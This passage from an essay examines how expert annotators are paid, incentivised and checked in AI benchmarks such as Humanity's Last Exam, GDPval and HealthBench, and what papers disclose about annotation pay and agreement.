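Experiments by Ho, Slivkins and colleagues showed that accuracy bonuses improved crowdworkers' labels on some tasks. James adds that the effect of these bonuses depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are, and warns that relying too heavily on rewards can crowd out people's own interest in the work.

Penalising disagreement also worked in the experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw. But the questions in that experiment had known answers, so it is weak evidence that penalties would work on a task where most people make the same mistake.

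Suppose the kidney specialist is sure an answer is unacceptable but thinks there is a 70% chance the majority will accept it. With a $5 bonus for matching the majority, she can expect $3.50 if she labels it acceptable and $1.50 if she labels it honestly. The project would be paying her to hide the knowledge it hired her for. The agreement figure would also lose its value, because it would partly measure how well annotators predict one another.

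A project that wants to offer a bonus should base it on items whose answers were established independently, mixed in with the rest so that annotators can't recognise them. The bonus should be small and come on top of full pay.

### Refusing to pay for labels that disagree

Some organisers refuse to pay for labels they consider wrong. In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), Denton, Díaz and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or not been paid for it. The figure is old and covers non-payment for any reason, but it shows how common rejected or unpaid work was.

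One argument against refusing pay is that a specialist who spends 15 minutes on an answer has done the work whether or not two colleagues agree with her. As Denton and colleagues point out, unclear instructions often cause rejections, so the annotator may lose pay because of the organisers' mistake. Clients on crowdwork platforms keep full rights to the data they reject. They could therefore use a dissenting label, for example to find ambiguous items, without paying for it. A crowdworker can also lose future jobs after a rejection, because other clients screen people by their acceptance rate.

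Organisers can reply that some work is careless or fraudulent. Nie and colleagues blocked about 14% of the workers on two of their datasets for poor results on easy items. If a project pays people who click at random, it attracts more of them and has less money for careful annotators.

This is a good argument for checking work and for ending a contract when someone repeatedly fails. It doesn't justify withholding pay for disagreement, which is poor evidence of fraud. Stronger evidence would be false credentials, labels submitted faster than anyone could read the items, or the same pasted reason on dozens of unrelated answers. Organisers can also limit their losses by starting each new annotator with a small batch, such as 20 items at $15 each, which caps the loss at $300.

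A workable policy would include these terms:

- The project pays for all work done in good faith, including labels it later corrects or discards.
- Quality checks decide who gets more work and which labels enter the dataset, but they do not reduce pay for finished work. The person who approves payments doesn't see agreement scores.
- Before dismissing anyone, the organisers show them the items in question, give specific reasons and let them respond. If the annotator turns out to be right, the organisers correct the reference label.
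- Annotators can appeal against a refusal to pay, just as they can against a closed account.

All three doctors would receive their $15 for the disputed ibuprofen answer. If the specialist kept disagreeing with the others, the organisers would ask for her reasons and check them against the guidelines before deciding whether she, the family doctors or the instructions were at fault.

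## What benchmarks labelled by experts measured and paid

Highly qualified annotators can still disagree and make mistakes, and two benchmarks from 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval, show why. Humanity's Last Exam awarded prizes for hard questions with a single correct answer. GDPval hired professionals to set tasks with no single correct answer, based on their own jobs, and to compare the results. Two other benchmarks, GPQA and HealthBench, are relevant to bonuses and to how to read an agreement figure.

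### GPQA and bonuses for hard questions

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search shouldn't be enough to answer them. According to Scale AI's web page on Humanity's Last Exam, high scores on GPQA are no longer a strong signal of progress, because leading models match or exceed human performance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

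GPQA paid bonuses and used expert validators, who check other people's questions. Bonuses suit this kind of work because a good question must be hard, but another expert must still be able to reach the same answer.

The details of a bonus matter, as this invented example shows. Suppose writers earn $40 per question, plus $15 if a second expert independently reaches their answer and a $15 difficulty bonus if a capable non-expert with web access does not. The last column shows the effect of paying the difficulty bonus only when the second expert has matched the answer.

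| Question | Second expert matches? | Non-expert matches? | Separate bonuses | Linked bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct key | Yes | No | $70 | $70 |
| Easy, with a correct key | Yes | Yes | $55 | $55 |
| Any question with a wrong key | No | No | $55 | $40 |

The expert bonus encourages writers to word questions clearly and check their answers, and the difficulty bonus discourages easy questions. But if the bonuses are separate, a question with a wrong key earns the writer as much as an easy question, because a non-expert who answers correctly is marked wrong. Linking the bonuses fixes this, unless the second expert makes the same mistake as the writer.

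Validators who earn a bonus for matching the answer key should earn the same bonus for documenting an error in it. Otherwise, they would lose money when they correctly disagree with the key.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its prizes

Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, according to the *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted could also be co-authors. Since only 550 questions won prizes, at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions (78%) earned their writers no money.

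A question qualified for human review only if several leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which they chose the public questions and a private set.

This filter makes the benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 70,000 different questions and 2% of them, or 1,400, have a wrong key. Nearly all 1,400 pass the filter, because a model that answers correctly won't match a wrong key, and a model that answers incorrectly will usually give some other wrong answer. If 13,000 questions pass altogether, about 11% of them have wrong keys. The true starting rate is unknown, and some of the 70,000 attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question, but any filter of this kind has the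 same effect.

Human reviewers then had to find the errors. All of them had a graduate degree in their field, and Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, recruited them through its Outlier platform. Phan and colleagues report that each question received one to three reviews in the first round, each lasting about three to five minutes. A specialist can spot ambiguous wording in that time, but can seldom work through a graduate-level problem. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution with each question, so reviewers could follow the argument instead of solving the problem themselves, which saved time but made subtle mistakes easier to miss.

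The organisers could have offered smaller prizes and spent the difference on a slower check, in which specialists solved the questions without seeing the answer key. At $100 an hour, having one specialist spend an hour on each of the 2,500 public questions would have cost $250,000, half the prize pool.

### What later checks found

After releasing the benchmark, the organisers invited outsiders to report errors through a bug bounty that ended in March 2025. They removed every question that someone had correctly flagged, as well as questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and replaced some of them with spare questions.

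Many doubtful answers remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues later added their own expert checks to their paper. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba and its language-model group Qwen, audited the whole public set in *HLE-Verified*.

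| Source | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Public set | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter was enough |
| The Decoder, on FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible |
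| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

These results differ partly because the checkers counted different things. Phan and colleagues' rate for biology, chemistry and health rose from 18% to 25% when they changed only the number of dissenters required. Those two figures are closer together than they would be if the experts had objected at random. If three experts each objected to a random tenth of the questions, at least one would object to 27% of them, but two or more would object to only about 3%. The experts were probably objecting to many of the same questions, which suggests that those questions had real problems.

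The physics result is imprecise. Even if the 99 questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 25%. The sample was not random, because the researchers kept only text questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning.

Zhai and colleagues accepted only 27% of the questions unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and the explanation doesn't affect a model's score.

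Their published scores allow a better estimate. When they retested GPT-5.2, its accuracy rose by 38.04 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and by 9.95 points on the full set of text questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The scores of four other models also give 26%, and those of the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

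About a quarter of the text questions therefore had a flaw in the wording or answer that the auditors thought worth correcting. Some of these flaws were only in notation, so fewer than a quarter may have had a wrong answer. But the 689 uncertain questions probably include errors that nobody has confirmed.

The auditors' expertise limited what they could settle. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could reliably establish the right answer. In engineering and the humanities, they marked as uncertain the answers to roughly three-quarters of the questions they had not accepted at the start. A project that wants a full audit has to recruit specialists in every subject again.

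Some corrections are also open to argument. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often a model should accept its own draft if it does both jobs. The original answer was a rate below 100%, because different hardware operations produce slightly different numbers. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But the question's writer may have meant what happens on real machines, in which case the question was ambiguous and the original answer was defensible.

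### Did the errors change the results?

Correcting the benchmark raised every model's score but hardly affected the ranking. Zhai and colleagues published before-and-after scores for seven models from 2025 and early 2026, and none overtook another, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 was 5.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the original questions and 3.5 points behind on the corrected ones. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. Wrong answer keys had therefore exaggerated some differences between models.

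The higher scores should be read with caution because language models helped with the audit. The auditors compared several models' answers to each question with the key, and models also suggested repairs. Two separate expert teams proposed corrections and human experts made the final decisions, but experts who see the models' answers may be swayed by them. If the models shared a mistake, the "corrected" key could now contain it and inflate their scores. Specialists could check for this by solving a random sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answers.

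Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. If the 15.4% of answers that experts disputed were all wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%.

The organisers have responded with HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety updates using internal checks and outside feedback. Its release of September 17, 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting errors tends to raise scores and adding harder questions tends to lower them, so a model's results on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

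HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half mainly testing reasoning and half mainly testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis uses it in its main index of model ability and has moved the original Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.1 points on 1,000 questions, compared with ±2.0 on the original 2,500. This loss of precision is small if the refined set has far fewer wrong answer keys. But Artificial Analysis describes only the set's composition and scoring, not who checked the answers, how often they disagreed or what they earned. To interpret small differences between models, users need an error rate for this set too.

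### GDPval and the limits of professional agreement

OpenAI was more selective about individual experts for GDPval, accepting fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each of the 44 occupations had at least five qualified people.

The experts wrote 1,320 tasks, and reviewers checked each one in at least three stages. A generalist made sure it met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided. Finally, another expert worked with the writer on improvements. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, but people decided what to change.

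OpenAI promoted most reviewers from among the task writers because their own tasks were good. This helped keep standards consistent. But it also meant the reviewers already shared the organisers' idea of a good task, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from outsiders would be.

OpenAI used 220 of the tasks to compare models with professionals. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. That produced nine verdicts per task, or 1,980 per model. This repetition matters because the experts often disagreed. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's, the new experts preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings.

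The published agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They calculated agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between the scores, so a tie and a win count as 50% agreement in both figures.

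Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct these figures for chance. They argued that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered. That objection is fair for the versions meant for unordered categories, but weighted kappa and the ordinal and interval versions of alpha are meant for ordered scores. Linearly weighted kappa measures the gap between two scores in the same way as GDPval's formula.

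A chance correction would make the agreement look much lower. Under GDPval's formula, two graders who assign verdicts at random in the same proportions will agree at least 50% of the time, whatever those proportions are. The highest possible corrected figure is therefore:

- between experts, (0.708 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.42
- between the automated grader and experts, (0.657 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.31

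The automated grader's raw agreement is only five points below the human expert's, so it seems to do 93% as well. After correction for chance agreement, calculated from pooled proportions as in Scott's pi, it does at best about 75% as well.

Chance may also explain part of why graders agreed most on the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but graders who assigned verdicts at random in the observed proportions would show the same pattern. GPT-4o beat the human's work only 12.5% of the time. If the human won all the rest, two such graders would agree 78% of the time.

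The automated grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which is where OpenAI would most want to use it. This may be because language models tend to favour their own output. The researchers also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them or was unlikely to do so reliably, so the 65.7% applies only to the other 208. They acknowledge these limits and still recommend expert comparison as the main method.

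Experts judging GDPval could consider a document's structure, style and appearance as well as its accuracy, so their disagreement doesn't imply the kind of error that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam. The average of nine verdicts per task across 220 tasks can still show which model professionals prefer.

### HealthBench and verdicts on rubrics

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, splits the judgement of an answer into separate criteria. Physicians wrote and checked rubrics for answers to health questions, and the organisers compared physicians' verdicts on individual criteria with a model grader's. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, even though a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion sounds easier to agree on than the overall quality of a report.

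The reliability implied by that figure depends on how often the answers met the criteria. Suppose two doctors had judged each case and agreed 77.5% of the time. If half of all verdicts were "met", alpha would be about 0.55. If 80% were "met", alpha would be only about 0.30, because random verdicts would agree 68% of the time.

The same problem affects the comparison with a model grader. In the 80% example, a grader that marked every criterion "met" without reading the answer would match an individual doctor's verdict 80% of the time, so it would appear to agree with doctors slightly better than doctors agree with each other.

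### Pay, hours and what readers can work out

Experts spent their time on different parts of the work for Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval, and neither paper gives enough information to calculate their hourly pay.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics; reviewers with graduate degrees | Professionals with at least 4 years' experience and 14 on average |
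| Main work | Writing and reviewing questions with one answer | Writing and reviewing tasks; comparing finished work |
| Checks per item | One to three short reviews, then a decision by organisers and expert reviewers | At least three reviews, five on average; three graders for each piece of model work |
| Published disagreement | Experts disputed 15.4% of answers | Experts agreed 70.8%, with half credit for a tie against a win |
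| Pay for writers | $5,000 or $500 for 550 questions; co-authorship | "Well compensated"; amount undisclosed |
| Pay for reviewers and graders | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Time spent writing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Time spent checking | About 3–5 minutes per review | Over an hour per comparison |
| Effective hourly pay | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |

The experts in both projects were highly qualified, but they still disagreed. Short reviews are a likely reason that so many doubtful answers remained in Humanity's Last Exam. GDPval's graders had much more time, but they were judging questions on which competent people differ. Giving the exam's reviewers more time, or collecting more verdicts on each GDPval task, would probably have helped more than hiring experts with even more experience.

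Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000. If every question took three hours to write, that comes to about $67 an hour across the 2,500 public questions, or less than $13 across all 13,000 questions that defeated the models. The lower figure is the fairer measure, because the people whose questions the organisers rejected also did the work, but it still leaves out the time spent on questions that did not defeat the models. No individual earned either average. At three hours a question, a writer received about $1,667 an hour for a top prize, $167 for a smaller one and nothing for the rest.

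Workers on Outlier have complained about unpaid time, which is a reason to ask what the exam's reviewers earned. The complaints don't show that these reviewers were underpaid, because they may have been paid quite differently from other people on the platform.

The GDPval researchers calculated each task's value by multiplying the time it would take at work by the median wage for that occupation. They valued the average public task at $398 and gave an average completion time of 9.49 hours. Dividing the value by the time therefore gives a typical wage, about $42 an hour, rather than what OpenAI paid. The researchers note that such wages probably understate the market cost of people with this much experience.

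These estimates are more useful for planning a similar project. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, and the researchers value that time at $86. At that rate, having three experts grade one attempt at each of the 220 tasks would cost about $57,000 per model, and three attempts would cost about $170,000. The cost could be lower if experts compare several models' work in one sitting, since they need to read the request and its files only once. It could be higher because experienced professionals may not accept the median wage.

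## What papers disclose and what a complete report contains

Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval do not give enough information to work out the experts' hourly pay, and neither do most papers that rely on annotators. Several research teams have audited what authors disclose, but these audits cover academic papers, not benchmarks that companies release without a paper.

### What the audits found

The largest audit, by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, covered 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. Their authors reported where the annotators came from for 90.4% of tasks and how many items were labelled for 86.0%, but they described annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%.

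| What authors disclosed | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| An agreement measure | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

The agreement figures make reporting look somewhat worse than it was because they include tasks with a single annotator, where there was no agreement to measure. The first row makes reporting look better than it was, because when authors labelled their own data, the audit counted the work as unpaid and the pay as disclosed, even if the paper never mentioned pay.

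More authors now mention payment, but those who do are hardly more likely to give a specific amount. They gave one for 64% of tasks with paid annotators in the earlier period and 66% in the later one. That amount could be a fee per item or a project total rather than an hourly rate.

The figure for pay disclosure is more reliable than the figure for usable guidelines. Two people who read the same papers agreed on 84.5% of tasks about whether authors had disclosed pay, but on only 66.2% about whether authors had released usable guidelines. The true disclosure rates may be lower than these figures, because the keyword search covered only titles and abstracts, and authors who mention annotation there probably describe it more fully than others do.

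The main results in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) come from five people who read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which annotators judged long pieces of generated text, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. The readers gave credit for any information on a subject, however thin, but found information on pay in only 29% of papers and on ethics review in 11%. Annotator agreement appeared in 46% of all papers, and in 51% of those with more than one annotator. Half of the papers covered seven or fewer of the 20 details on the team's list, and none covered all 20.

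The typical paper used three annotators and 170 items. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 9% reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human judgements.

The two audits' figures for pay differ partly because they cover different kinds of work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors were consistently more likely to omit details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control when annotators judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the year of publication. The researchers suggest that some authors judge the outputs themselves and don't say so. Another likely reason is that the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, while a human evaluation is often a short passage near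 the end of a paper about something else.

In a single benchmark project, doctors might write the answer key and later judge the models' answers. Authors are more likely to leave the judging undocumented. Documentation also matters when papers use human labels to validate a model grader, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers. If the labels came from two hurried students, the grader's agreement with them may be very weak evidence that it is accurate.

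### What missing pay figures mean

A paper that doesn't disclose pay doesn't prove that pay was low. The annotators may have been salaried colleagues, or the authors may have paid well but lacked the space to report it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly refuse to treat missing information as evidence that a practice was absent.

The average of published pay rates may be higher than typical pay, because authors who paid well have more reason to disclose the figure than those who paid badly. A reviewer who finds no figure should ask for one rather than assume the pay was low.

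### Whether checklists work

The best evidence that a checklist can change what authors disclose comes from NeurIPS, which introduced one with a question on hourly pay in 2021. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* compares papers that used crowdworkers before and after:

| Disclosed in the paper | NeurIPS 2020 (34 papers) | NeurIPS 2021 (48 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 12% | 54% |
| Ethics review | 18% | 19% |
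| Consent | 9% | 17% |
| Demographics | 12% | 10% |

The samples are small, but a jump from four papers to 26 is too large to attribute to chance. As a rough comparison, ICLR introduced a code of ethics in the same year without a question on pay, and 13% of its crowdwork papers disclosed pay both before and after. Disclosure of ethics review hardly changed at NeurIPS, although the checklist asked about that too. This may be because authors could decide that ethics review didn't apply to them, whereas anyone who hires crowdworkers has paid them something. The current NeurIPS checklist no longer asks about hourly pay, so it may be less effective at getting papers to disclose it.

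The same study found much fuller disclosure in psychology. Of 268 psychology papers from 2021 that mentioned Mechanical Turk, 72% disclosed ethics review and 65% disclosed pay. Nearly all of these papers studied the participants' own behaviour, which makes the need for ethics review clearer but doesn't explain why AI researchers so rarely disclosed pay.

The evidence on the ACL checklist, introduced in 2022, is less encouraging. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each annotation task by the share of relevant details reported, so a task with one annotator lost no points for lacking an agreement figure. The researchers then fitted a trend to the scores from before 2022, extended it and compared it with the later scores. This method, called an interrupted time series, can detect both a sudden jump and a change in the rate of improvement.

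Scores had been rising steadily since 2018, moved up modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. The growing number of model evaluations, which tend to score low, cannot fully explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset projects levelled off at about the same time.

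This doesn't show that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period from which to project a trend, and early improvements are usually the easiest. The score is also an imprecise measure of the checklist's effect, because it covers up to 21 details, many of which the checklist doesn't ask for, and leaves out two that it does, consent and ethics approval. An effect on pay disclosure could therefore be hidden in the average. Pay disclosure rose by 26 percentage points between the two periods, but some of that increase would probably have happened without the checklist.

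ACL Rolling Review now publishes authors' checklist answers with accepted papers, starting with the 2025 edition of EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 73,922 answers from that conference's 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9% of the justifications for "no" in the main track to be poor or in bad faith.

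Jinnath and Zhao based that judgement entirely on length, counting a justification as inadequate if it was empty or had no more than ten words. "All annotators were authors, so nobody was paid" has eight words but would be a good answer to D2, the question on recruitment and pay. A long justification can also be evasive. The 44.9% is therefore only a rough sign of how little authors wrote. The empty answers, about a tenth of the 2,074 justifications, are better evidence of carelessness.

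On every question, including D2, more than a quarter of the justifications for "no" were empty or had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao also report that "yes" answers were over 3.5 times rarer in section D, the part on annotators, than in the rest of the checklist. But "not applicable" is a proper answer for the many papers that used no annotators, so a useful rate for D2 would count only the papers that did.

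Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) had at least one, and 77 of them had one in section D. In those 77, the authors indicated that they had used no annotators but then answered "yes" to a question about them.

A "yes" isn't proof of disclosure either. Authors have to cite a section of the paper, but Jinnath and Zhao found that the section sometimes didn't address the question. They didn't test how often this happened. *ConfReady* (2025), which presents a tool that helps authors draft their answers, also notes earlier evidence that checklists don't always match the papers. Authors have an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 earlier submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may have more to report, but authors could easily conclude that answering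 "yes" improves their chances.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count and a form that disables follow-up questions when they don't apply. Disabling those questions would prevent most contradictions, but a minimum word count would encourage padding and reject the eight-word answer about unpaid authors. The NeurIPS experience suggests that a required box for effective hourly pay and the hours used to calculate it would be more useful.

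### A complete statement and a weak one

Suppose the ibuprofen project has grown into a public benchmark of 500 chatbot answers about drug safety. The paper could include this statement:

> Thirteen licensed doctors, none of them an author, labelled the answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Nine are family doctors and four are kidney specialists; eight work in Ireland and five in Kenya. We recruited through two professional associations. Nineteen doctors took a paid one-hour trial, and we hired the 13 who judged at least 17 of 20 clear-cut answers correctly. Each received two hours of training on 30 pilot answers, which are not in the benchmark. We then froze the instructions (Appendix A). Two doctors labelled each of 150 randomly chosen answers, without conferring or knowing which answers had two labellers. One doctor labelled each of the other 350. The pairs agreed on 132 of the 150 answers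 (88%). Krippendorff's nominal alpha was 0.69 (95% bootstrap interval 0.55–0.82). When one doctor chose "acceptable", the other did so 92% of the time; for "unacceptable", it was 77%. A senior pharmacologist read both doctors' reasons, without names, and settled the 18 disagreements. We also publish the original labels. At the same rate of disagreement, a second doctor would dispute about 42 of the 350 single labels. We paid $112 an hour for the trial, training and labelling, which took an average of 13 hours per doctor. Paperwork took another, unpaid hour, so effective pay averaged $104 an hour. The lowest for any doctor was $98. Every doctor said this was at least what they normally earn. The doctors' pay came to $19,600, including trial fees for the six we did not hire. The pharmacologist worked for four hours at the same rate. The doctors were contractors of our university. Their contract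 guaranteed payment for labels we discarded, allowed them to discuss their pay, gave them a right of appeal and barred anyone from training models on the labels. The university's ethics board found the project exempt before we began recruiting. All the doctors agreed to the publication of their labels under anonymous identifiers. We asked them not to use chatbots, and none reported doing so.

Many authors would write something much shorter: "Experts were fairly paid; kappa was substantial." That could be an honest description of the same project, but a reviewer who had only this sentence could not tell:

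- who the experts were, whether they knew about kidney drugs or whether they were the paper's own authors;
- what training they received, and whether they discussed the answers before anyone measured agreement;
- how many answers had a second label, and therefore how many labels nobody had checked;
- which kappa the authors calculated and how precise it was (on Landis and Koch's scale, the interval in the full statement runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect");
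- whether the experts agreed on "unacceptable", the rarer label and the one that matters most for safety;
- who settled the disagreements, and whether the original labels still exist;
- what "fairly" means, since $112 an hour for labelling alone would have come to only $80 across all 14 hours;
- where the experts lived, what their contract allowed and whether an ethics board had considered the project.

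The full statement also reveals weaknesses that the short version leaves out. An hour of paperwork went unpaid, and agreement on "unacceptable" was only fair. Knowing this, a reviewer might reasonably ask for second labels on every answer that a single doctor had rejected.

Mei and colleagues offer a description of their own audit, in under 200 words, as a minimum template. It covers the annotators, their training and their agreement, but omits pay and ethics review. It also reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54, while the methods section reports 81% and 0.51. Authors can avoid such mismatches by calculating each figure once and copying it from the same file each time.

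### Cost, privacy and commercial secrecy

Mei and colleagues accept that documentation takes time and that teams working quickly may have other priorities. They still want basic documentation whenever people judge a model's output, and they want authors to be open about what they left out. Writing the statement takes little work if the organisers have kept records of hours and payments, but measuring agreement costs money. In the example, labelling 150 answers a second time took 30 hours and cost $3,360, about 17% of the doctors' total pay. A team that can't afford this can still help readers by writing "one doctor labelled each answer, and we did not measure agreement".

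Poor documentation also passes costs on to others. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their hand-checked sample of 72 annotation tasks cost €6,300 in staff time, or about €88 per task. The original authors could have listed the same details in a few minutes, and only they could have supplied any that were missing from the papers.

Annotators' privacy is a better reason to leave something out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that authors should not collect unnecessary or unsafe sensitive information just to meet demands for demographic detail. Annotators' political views may matter when they label hate speech, but have little relevance when they judge whether ibuprofen harms a patient's kidneys. The statement above gives specialties and countries separately because, in a small group, a reader who saw them together might be able to identify the only kidney specialist in Kenya. Anonymous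 identifiers won't protect that doctor if the published data list specialty and country beside each label. Pay is easier to disclose safely, since the average, minimum and most common hourly rates reveal little about any one person.

Companies may also want to hide what they pay, in case competitors use the figure to recruit their experts. This concern is understandable, but it is limited for the many companies that already advertise their rates to attract applicants. A company that won't publish its exact rate can publish a minimum, such as "every expert earned at least $90 an hour, counting all time worked", or have an outside auditor confirm what it pays. If it does neither, it should write "we do not disclose pay" instead of "experts were fairly paid", which readers can't check.

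Keeping pay secret doesn't justify withholding information about the labels. A company can report how many experts judged each item, how often they agreed and who settled their disagreements without revealing its pay rates, suppliers or test questions.
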